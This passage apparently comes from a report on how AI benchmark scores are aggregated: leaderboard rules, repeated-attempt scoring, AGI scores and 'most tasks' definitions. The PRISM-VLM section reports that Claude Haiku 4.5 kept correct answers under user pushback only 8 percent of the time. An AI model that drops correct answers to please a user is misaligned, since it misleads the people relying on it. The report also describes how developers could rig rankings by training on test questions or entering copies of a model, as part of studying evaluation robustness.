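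These conditions make a compensatory exam less risky. A lawyer who passed with a poor essay score has usually written many papers at law school, where teachers could notice any trouble building an argument. A doctor who passed Step 3 with weak results on the simulated cases still works under supervision during residency. An AI system that has only taken the exam has had none of these checks, so an evaluator can't assume that someone else has looked for gaps.

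Examiners also leave out abilities that they can take for granted in people. A bar exam usually lasts two days at most, and doesn't check whether a candidate can remember a client's instructions for six months or notice that a colleague has misunderstood them. Nearly everyone who finishes law school can do both to some extent. An evaluator has to test an AI system for such abilities directly, because a high score in law is much weaker evidence of them than it would be in a person.

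The same problem limits what we can conclude from evidence that an exam predicts good work. USMLE cites research showing that doctors with better scores tend to have better patient outcomes. Those doctors all had medical training, so the correlation shows how much exam knowledge matters among people who already have a doctor's other skills. We can't infer from it how well a system with the same knowledge but without those skills would treat patients.

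Andrew Bean and colleagues tested one of those other skills in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. The participants often left out important details and didn't always pick up the right suggestion when a model offered it.

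The models were GPT-4o and two others from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but higher scores on multiple-choice medical questions wouldn't show that they are, because those questions already contain the facts a doctor would have to get from the patient.

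## Does the choice of rule change which language model ranks first?

A licensing exam compares each candidate with a fixed standard, while a leaderboard compares AI models with each other, usually by giving them all the same tasks and combining each model's scores into one number. Leaderboards combine scores in several ways, and studies of how much the method matters seem at first to contradict each other.

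### How leaderboards combine tasks

The most common method is the arithmetic mean. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two early collections of language tasks, use it, and so does MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The mean makes sense only if a point on one task is worth about as much as a point on another. That is doubtful when one task is scored by accuracy and another by how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

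HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, originally used the mean win rate to avoid this problem, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). A model's win rate on a task is the share of rivals it beats, and its total is the average of these shares. Only the order of the models on each task matters, so the tasks don't need a common scale. The rule is still compensatory, because beating every rival on one task makes up for losing to every rival on another.

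Researchers also rank models by their median score, which doesn't depend on how low a model scores on its worst tasks, as long as these make up less than half of the total. Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it does better on more than half of the tasks. Rating systems such as Elo, which is used in chess, give each AI model a number for its strength. The gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other.

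Some of these choices make no difference. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, proved that average rank, mean win rate and Elo-style ratings put models in the same order if every model attempts every task. If M models attempt a task and none tie, the model in place r beats M − r of its M − 1 rivals, so

win rate = (M − r) / (M − 1)

A model's average rank therefore determines its mean win rate exactly. The ratings give the same order because the fitting procedure matches each model's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and a higher rating means a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival. The proof doesn't cover leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers and some models may face weaker opponents than others.

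A win rate ignores the size of wins, so it can favor a program whose errors are larger on average, as Shchur and colleagues' own results for forecasting programs show. AutoETS, a traditional statistical method, had a win rate of 33 percent, compared with 20 percent for a simple baseline that repeats the previous season's values. But its errors were 27 percent larger than the baseline's on a geometric average. AutoETS must have failed badly on some tasks, and the win rate counted those failures the same as narrow defeats.

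### How a third model can reverse the other two

Suppose models A and B attempt five tasks, and then a third model, C, joins the leaderboard.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 | 78 | 64 | 62 | 73.2 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 78 | 76 | 74 | 67 | 65 | 72 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 77 | 75 | 73 | 66 | 64 | 71 | | 20% |

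C scores one point less than B on every task, as a slightly smaller version of B might. B beats C on all five tasks, but A beats C on only three, so B overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed. A still ranks first by mean, median and pairwise majority.

HELM's top two models in 2023, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, also swapped places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) expect such reversals to be common, because companies often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths. The largest then gets easy wins over the smaller ones. A company could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its model.

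The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that rules based only on rankings can't avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose a rule turns each task's ranking of three or more models into an overall ranking. It would be reasonable to want all of the following:

- The rule always produces a full ranking, whatever the results on the tasks.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
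- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on how a third model does.
- No single task decides the result whatever happens on the others.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all four conditions. Mean win rate breaks the third. Pairwise majority meets the third but breaks the first, because it can produce a cycle, as in Fishburn's example of three options that each beat one of the others. A lexicographic rule breaks the fourth, because the first task decides every comparison unless the models tie on it.

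The theorem doesn't apply to the mean and the median because they use the scores themselves, but they require scores that are comparable across tasks. HELM's organisers accepted this requirement in 2025, when they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues report that the organisers chose the mean because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with small changes in the scores.

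In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from GLUE's leaderboard of 30 and added the others one at a time. On average, the additions changed the existing order about eight times under the Borda count, a voting method that gives the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. They changed it about three times under two rules based on pairwise majority, and never under the mean.

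### Which rules are hardest to manipulate?

Mean win rate has an advantage against another form of cheating, in which a developer raises a model's score on a task by training it on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. They assumed that training produces a perfect score on those tasks and leaves the other scores unchanged, which favors the developer. The table shows the median over all the models on two leaderboards. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

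| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A rough calculation shows why mean win rate is much harder to manipulate than mean score. Suppose a model averages 50 percent on 24 tasks and the leader averages 70 percent, a total gap of 480 points. A perfect score on one task adds about 50 points, so the developer needs perfect scores on ten tasks to overtake the leader. If instead the model beats half of its rivals on each task and the leader beats 95 percent of them, the total gap is 24 × 45 = 1,080 points. Coming first on a task still adds only 50, so the developer needs to come first on 22 tasks. More tasks are needed because the leader is only 5 points below the maximum win rate, compared with 30 points below the maximum score.

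These medians describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, only about 1 percent of models or fewer could reach first place by cheating on five tasks under any of the four rules. On MMLU, which had 22 models, the figures were 14 percent (three models) under the mean and 5 percent (one model) under mean win rate. Both counts include the existing leader, which needs no training to be first, so cheating on five subjects could have moved two other models to the top under the mean and none under mean win rate.

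Gordienko and colleagues kept the set of models fixed, so their results don't cover the trick of submitting slightly worse copies of a model. Mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to manipulate by training on test questions, but unlike the mean, the median and pairwise majority, it lets such copies change the order of other models. An organiser who prefers mean win rate should limit how many versions of a model each company can enter.

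### How much do real rankings change?

On GLUE, the leading system stayed first under all five voting rules that Rofin and colleagues compared with the mean in their main test. The human baseline, however, ranked 15th by mean score but second under two rules that reward first places on individual tasks. On SuperGLUE, people ranked first under three of the five rules. Their position depended heavily on the rule because they had the best scores on several tasks but did worse than many systems on others. The systems in that study are long out of date, but people and AI systems still differ greatly in which tasks they do well.

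Two studies found much more stable rankings. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 language models use long texts, and *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) tested 42 small or inexpensive models that handle both images and text. Both benchmarks use a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores. The table shows the correlation between the original ranking and the ranking under each alternative rule, where 1 means an identical order. The ATLAS figures are for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

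| Alternative rule | ATLAS | PRISM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Lowest score | 0.945 | 0.946 |

These correlations are weaker evidence about first place than they look. If the leader of 26 models fell to fourth and the next three each moved up a place, the two rankings would still correlate at 0.996. The correlation is high mainly because strong models stay well above weak ones under any sensible rule, but individual models can still move far. In ATLAS, one model moved seven places when the lowest score replaced the harmonic mean. In PRISM-VLM, models' ranks differed by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means.

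Whether the choice of rule changes the leader depends partly on how close its rivals are. In PRISM-VLM, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.719 to the runner-up's 0.675 and stayed first under every rule in the table. The top two models in ATLAS scored 77.8 and 77.1, a gap smaller than the margin of error of roughly one or two points, so a change in their order would mean little, whichever rule caused it.

Whether the rule changes the ranking also depends on how closely the tasks agree. If every task put the models in the same order, all of these rules would give that order too. In ATLAS, the seven abilities measured at several text lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with each other. ATLAS also uses ordinary averages to combine abilities into three categories before it takes the harmonic mean. Much of the offsetting of low scores by high ones has therefore already happened by the last step, so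 changing only that step is a mild test of whether the rule matters.

The models whose ranks change most tend to have one very low score. PRISM-VLM includes a test of whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user pushes back, and the results are largely unrelated to accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its correct answers through all three rounds of pressure only 8 percent of the time, although it scored between 0.37 and 0.84 on the other six tests. Its arithmetic mean is 0.55, slightly above the 0.53 of InternVL3.5-2B, a much smaller model with more even scores. Under the harmonic mean, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.31 and ranks 36th, while InternVL3.5-2B scores 0.47 and ranks 28th.

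Two rules can rank models in the same order and still give them different scores. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30, which has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. If every model on a leaderboard had a similar weakness, the two means could differ by about 16 points for each model without changing the order. The order is enough for choosing among models, but finding out whether any of them has reached a particular level requires the score, which depends much more on the rule.

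The choice of tasks can matter more than the rule, so organisers should probably spend more time on it. Extending ATLAS from 128,000 tokens to a million changed the leader from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Claude Opus 4.6. In PRISM-VLM, dropping the test of resistance to pressure lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.89, further than any alternative rule did. Perlitz and colleagues simulated different selections of HELM's 16 groups of tasks and found that neighbouring models at the top swapped places 22 percent of the time.

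### Repeated attempts at the same question

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often let them try several times. They then have to combine the attempts, just as they combine tasks. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is a disjunctive rule, and requiring every attempt to succeed is a conjunctive one. If a model has a chance p of success on each of k independent attempts, then

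chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

If a model has a probability p = 0.9 of succeeding on each of k = 8 independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is almost exactly 100 percent, and the chance that all eight succeed is 43 percent. An evaluator could therefore describe the same model as nearly perfect by the first measure or as failing more often than not by the second.

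The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 percent of the questions and never the rest, while another has a 70 percent chance of solving each one.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 70% | nearly 100% | 6% |

The erratic model is better for finding mathematical proofs if a computer can check each one, because failed attempts waste only time and computing power. The steady model is safer for paying out refunds without supervision, as long as its owner can identify the cases it gets wrong and send them to a person. The average score over single attempts doesn't show which model suits which use.

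Requiring models to get several things right together sometimes changes their scores far more than their ranking. In one PRISM-VLM test, each prompt contains three to five questions about an image, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 on this test, compared with 0.74 on single questions. When Park and Kim gave partial credit instead, the overall ranking still correlated at 0.98 with the original.

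A very accurate model can lose many points when it has to answer each question correctly on every one of several attempts. Suppose a model has an independent 3 percent chance of error on each attempt at any question. It scores 97 percent on single attempts, but only 86 percent if it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row. If it instead always failed the same 3 percent of questions and no others, it would score 97 percent either way.

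## Can an average say how general an AI system is?

Judging how general an AI system is requires a score on a fixed scale, whereas ranking systems requires only their order. The best-known proposal, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is a plain average. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and it scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means AGI.

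### Ten domains with ten points each

The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on about a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains, leaving out physical skills, and gave each 10 percent of the total. Each domain has its own narrower tests. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask for an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or the plot of a film from last weekend.

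| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

As a test of whether a system is AGI, this rule is conjunctive, because no domain can contribute more than 10 points and a system therefore reaches 100 only with full marks on all ten. It looks compensatory because a point for mathematics makes up for a missing point for memory in the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the definition as requiring parity with people across the whole profile.

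Each domain is capped at 10 points, so nine domains can supply at most 90. A system with a total of 95 must therefore score at least 5 on its weakest domain, but a system with a total of 90 could score zero on one. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 with zero for memory storage, and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' account of intelligence fits badly with adding up scores. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, however good the other parts are. If that is right, three more points for memory storage should improve GPT-5 far more than three more for speed, but either would raise its total from 57 to 60. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total could mislead, recommend reporting the profile with it, and say that other weights could be reasonable.

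Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of using a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses in practice. Developers often make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text, such as all the code in a project. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This is a claim about how well one ability can replace another, so it can be retested as systems improve.

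Both models in the table are now old, and newer profiles on this scale are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. Google DeepMind proposed profiles on ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), but illustrated them with hypothetical systems.

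*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) is the nearest substitute for an update of GPT-5's score of 57, but it uses eight different dimensions, so nobody can convert its results into an updated score. It estimates that two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall capability among the systems it covers. In nearly all the systems, memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. These results suggest that profiles were still uneven in 2026.

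### Averaging the averages

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a system is not general if it fails completely at memory or perception, whatever its average score. Fourati wants a measure that rewards sufficient ability in every domain, and builds it from power means, a family of averages that ranges from the lowest score through the ordinary average to the highest score.

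Choosing one power p would mean choosing how far strengths may offset weaknesses. Fourati avoids the choice by averaging over all the values from −1, the harmonic mean, to 1, the ordinary average:

score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with the same score in every domain keeps that score at every p, because all its power means are equal. An uneven system's score falls as p falls. Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 at p = 1, which matches the table if working memory gets 5 points instead of 4. GPT-5's score drops to 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and almost nothing at p = −0.5 and below. Averaged over the whole range of p, GPT-5 scores 24, and GPT-4, which scores zero in four domains, gets 7.

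This still requires choosing how much compensation to allow, because someone has to pick the range of p. With a range from 0 to 1 instead, GPT-5 would score about 46. There is also no obvious reason to weight every value of p in the range equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an amnesiac system that gets full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage. It scores 90 on the plain average and about 38 on Fourati's measure, the same as a system that scores 38 out of 100 in every domain. It seems odd to call the two equally general, because the amnesiac system could match an educated adult at any task that fits in one sitting, while the other would fall well short in every domain. But a score of 90 would also mislead an employer who needs an assistant to learn a job over several months.

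### How much depends on one zero

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would reduce the geometric mean, and every power mean with a negative p, to zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks. The paper describes this value as a small constant for numerical stability, or as the least competence that a test could detect.

The geometric mean depends heavily on the size of the floor. The table shows the results recalculated from the profile that adds up to 58, with only the value for memory storage changed.

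| Memory storage, out of 100 | Plain average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, replaced by a trillionth of full marks | 58 | 4 | 22.5 |
| 0, replaced by a millionth of full marks | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| 1, or 0 replaced by 1 percent of full marks | 58 | 39 | 36 |
| 10 | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| 30 | 61 | 55 | 55 |

With ten domains, making the floor ten times smaller multiplies the geometric mean by 10^(−1/10), which lowers it by about a fifth. Nothing about GPT-5 determines how small the floor should be. Fourati writes that the geometric mean falls to near zero for both models, but the paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, a value that comes mostly from the choice of floor.

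Fourati's own measure is steadier when the floor is already tiny. Shrinking the floor from a millionth to a trillionth changes the score by only about 1.5 points, because the power means with p well above zero hardly depend on the floor. But if the floor represents the least skill a test can detect, 1 percent is far more realistic than a millionth, and with that floor GPT-5 scores 36.

Coarse marking makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole percentage points of the total, so the smallest mark above zero on a domain is 10 out of 100. If a lenient examiner gave GPT-5 one such mark for memory storage, its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 24 to 49, while the plain average would rise by only one point. A rule that puts this much weight on the lowest score needs very precise measurement near zero, which these tests don't provide.

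The result also depends on how scores are combined within each domain, since each domain score is itself a sum of narrower scores. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing come from full marks for recognising speech and most of the marks for its voice. It gets none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling the sounds in words apart. Fourati shows that using geometric means within the domains lowers the auditory processing score from 60 percent to nearly zero. The score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 percent to 19 percent if the narrower tests keep their weights, or to 5 percent if they count equally.

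Fourati concludes that even 24 is optimistic. But one of the ten tests of speed involves drawing circles with a mouse, and failing it shouldn't cancel the scores for the rest of a domain. Anyone who refuses to let strengths offset weaknesses has to say which abilities are indispensable, and that case is easier to make for memory than for drawing circles or keeping a beat.

### Does the stricter score match other benchmarks?

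Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with two difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where one version of the model scored about 18 percent and another about 10. GPT-4's 7 is close to its score of about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The plain averages, 58 for GPT-5 and 27 for GPT-4, are much further from these results.

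This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are. In Fourati's own data, GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 94 percent on one mathematics contest and 1 percent on a harder set of contest problems. Its score on a test of long texts was 61.6, close to GPT-5's plain average. A researcher who looks through enough benchmarks can find a score that matches almost any number.

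GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). On the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave, it scored 0.43 percent, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. A measure of generality can't match both scores. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test whether a system remembers last week's conversation, and GPT-5's weakness at this is the main reason its score on Fourati's measure is so low.

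Better evidence would show that the measure predicts something the plain average doesn't. For example, researchers could check whether, among models with equal averages, those with more even scores do better on new tasks that combine several abilities. Fourati's comparison of two models with two different benchmarks can't show this.

The measure works better when no score is zero. Fourati also applies it to the results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro comes first on both this measure, with 67, and the plain average, with 72. Recalculating the other scores shows that second place depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 to 57, but Claude is ahead on Fourati's measure, by about 40 to 37.

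That reversal seems reasonable, since GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5 percent at finding things on a screen and Claude scored 36.2. But tiny differences near zero still have a large effect. Claude got 1.6 percent on the hard contest problems and GPT-5.1 got 1.0. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6, Claude's lead would have shrunk by about half.

### Does the human case for totals carry over?

Fourati cites the positive correlations among people's mental test scores, known as the positive manifold, as a sign that abilities depend on one another. Psychologists usually conclude instead that if tests share a general factor, a single source of variation that affects all of them, then a total score reliably estimates that factor.

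Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They removed near-duplicates from a public repository of language models, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

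Ilić and Gignac argued that a reliable general factor would justify using overall scores to compare models. Their results support this for the models they studied, although the tests were fairly similar to one another and none covered spatial ability. Most of the models were also small, and half had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

The results give less support to dividing AI systems' abilities into the domains used for people. Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics beneath the general factor, but that model produced impossible negative variances. A simpler model with one extra factor for knowledge and reading fitted better. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains may still be a sensible checklist of what people can do, but AI systems' abilities need not divide into the same domains.

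A general factor also can't show how general a system is compared with a person. Correlations measure whether the same models do relatively well on different tests, and they don't depend on the average score on each test. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 on memory. The two tests correlate perfectly, so they rank the models in the same order, but all three models have almost no memory. If every model scored zero on memory, the scores wouldn't vary, and researchers looking for a general factor would have to leave the test out.

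This matters much less for IQ. Test publishers set the average on each subtest by testing a large sample of people and use the total to compare one person with others. An AGI score compares a machine with people, so it must reflect weaknesses that all machines share.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the general factor in AI has weakened as developers have specialised. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single weighted sum could capture. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the sum captured 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It captured 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onwards, when systems trained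 to reason at length arrived.

The fall from 92 to 64 percent is weak evidence because it compares eight models with four. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to test for a second factor. They are also too few to estimate the first reliably. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to check for chance results, the share reached 64 percent about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such figures more often with only four models. When Krakauer pooled all the models with complete scores on these benchmarks, the share stayed above 90 percent throughout.

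Newer models tend to be better at everything, so pooling them with older ones makes all the tests correlate. Krakauer therefore added a benchmark of graduate-level science and removed the effect of release date. The share fell from 90 to 77 percent across 19 models. Comparing models released within a few months of each other gave a similar result, with 92 percent for one group of seven and 77 percent for the next seven.

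This smaller decline has better support, but specialisation may not be the only cause. Average scores in the two groups rose from 59 to 80 percent. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink, so random errors make up more of the variation and lower the correlations.

Other research still finds a strong general factor. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that a single component captured 79 percent of the variation in scores among leading models, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a figure of 82 percent for creativity scores across 83 models. An average is therefore still a reasonable way to compare broadly similar models on the kinds of test that researchers have studied, but these findings do not show how close any of those models comes to human generality.

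### What has to be true before a total means anything

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates three requirements for an overall score. The components must share a scale, it must be acceptable for a high score on one to offset a low score on another, and the result must extend beyond the cases tested. Meeting one requirement doesn't help meet the others.

Scoring every domain from 0 to 10 doesn't make the scores comparable. GPT-4's 4 points for mathematics came from full marks for arithmetic and half marks for algebra and probability. Its 4 points for memory retrieval came from producing ideas quickly, with none for avoiding made-up facts. These aren't the same amount of ability in any clear sense. Full marks are easier to compare because they mean human-level performance in every domain. A score of 100 therefore has a fairly clear meaning, but GPT-5's score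 of 57 doesn't mean that it had covered 57 percent of the distance to AGI.

Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on the use. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tests an AI assistant on two kinds of research request, with a lawyer checking each memo, and accepts serious defects in up to 3 percent of final memos. In the invented results, defects remain in 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses and 18 of 200 about notice periods. If 90 percent of the firm's requests were about termination clauses, the overall rate would be 1.35 percent, within the firm's limit, even though nearly one in eleven clients asking about notice periods would get a defective memo.

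Reynolds also treats some errors as red lines. In the same example, a single citation in a final memo that leads to no source rules out that use of the assistant, however good the rest of the work is.

The requirement to extend beyond the test is especially hard to meet for a claim about generality. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics and programming may be generally capable, or it may depend on something the tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats or questions that contain all the necessary information. Reynolds points out that both explanations fit the same scores, so adding a fourth subject in the same format does little to decide between them. Evaluators learn more by changing the suspected condition, for instance by giving the system a task that takes weeks or leaving it to find the information itself.

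Reporting only the profile of scores avoids choosing weights and would have made GPT-5's missing memory obvious. But readers must then combine the scores themselves, and anyone who has to decide whether a system counts as AGI, or whether to buy it, still needs a rule.

Even a profile can hide important failures, because each entry is itself a total. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. Someone who saw only the average score would have concluded that the extra text made almost no difference.

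Reynolds asks developers to keep enough detail for others to check the claims they want to make, but not to publish everything. How much detail is enough depends on the claim. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. A company that wants to transcribe meetings needs to know the first result and a music teacher needs to know the second, but neither could learn this from the combined score.

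## What do "most tasks" and percentile definitions of AGI require?

Many definitions of AGI require a system to reach a set level of human performance on "most" tasks, rather than a total score. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Two weeks later Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that Astra did not seem to him to meet OpenAI's own definition, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). Brockman and Legg were judging the same system by the same definition, which doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", how to count it, or which humans a system has to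 outperform.

### Levels of AGI

Legg had already helped to write a more detailed scheme, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025). It rates AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

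| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of people who are fluent and literate in English. The tasks are mental and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023, the researchers rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

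The researchers think Competent AGI comes closest to most earlier definitions, but they match OpenAI's definition with the Exceptional level. On that reading, a system has to outperform 99 percent of skilled workers, which is much harder than outperforming the typical one.

### What "most" does to a profile

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system's score on each is its percentile among skilled adults. If "most" means more than half, the system reaches a level when at least 51 of its scores do, so only its 51st-highest score matters. If "most" means at least a share q of n tasks, the score that matters is the one in place qn, rounded up, counting from the highest.

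This is the t-out-of-m rule, or equivalently an ordered weighted average with all its weight on one rank. If the rule requires 51 percent of 100 tasks, a system can fail completely at 49 and still qualify, but a system that is the best in the world at 50 and below the threshold on the rest does not. A system at the 49th percentile on every task isn't Competent, although it nearly matches the typical skilled adult at everything.

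A hypothetical system called Jagged is at the 99.5th percentile on 30 of 100 tasks, the 92nd on 25, the 70th on 15, the 55th on 15 and the 5th on the last 15. Another hypothetical system, Flat, is at the 60th percentile on all 100 tasks.

| Meaning of "most" | Score that matters | Jagged | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent of tasks | 51st best | 92nd percentile: Expert | 60th percentile: Competent |
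| 80 percent | 80th best | 55th percentile: Competent | 60th percentile: Competent |
| 95 percent | 95th best | 5th percentile: Emerging at best | 60th percentile: Competent |

Jagged drops from Expert to Emerging without any change in its abilities, and goes from being rated above Flat to being rated below it.

*Levels of AGI* supports more than one of these readings. The researchers call the exact percentage of tasks required an open research question, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100, since people count as generally intelligent without doing consistently well at everything. In the same passage, they write that a system that passes the majority of the benchmark has the associated level for practical purposes. They also write that evaluators can rule out a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The "very high" percentage is probably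 the best guide to what they intended, because it comes where they discuss the required share directly.

### Counting the tasks

The result also depends on how finely the examiner divides the tasks. Suppose a system is Competent on programming and three others out of ten tasks. If the examiner replaces programming with separate tasks for four programming languages, and the system is Competent on all four, it is now Competent on seven of 13 tasks, a majority.

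Adding tasks can have the opposite effect. *Levels of AGI* calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers can add new tasks. If a system passes 55 of 100 tasks and testers then add 15 they know it fails, its share drops to 48 percent. Testers who look for failures will find important gaps, but the share then depends partly on how hard they looked.

"Economically valuable work" raises the same problem, because an examiner could count occupations, hours or wages. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition because the set of tasks keeps growing. Growth alone doesn't prevent assessment, because evaluators could sample tasks at random, as pollsters sample growing populations. But a random sample requires an agreed list to draw from, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard distribution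 of tasks. Evaluators can choose one, such as a government survey of what workers do, but their result then applies only to the work in that survey.

### Choosing the people

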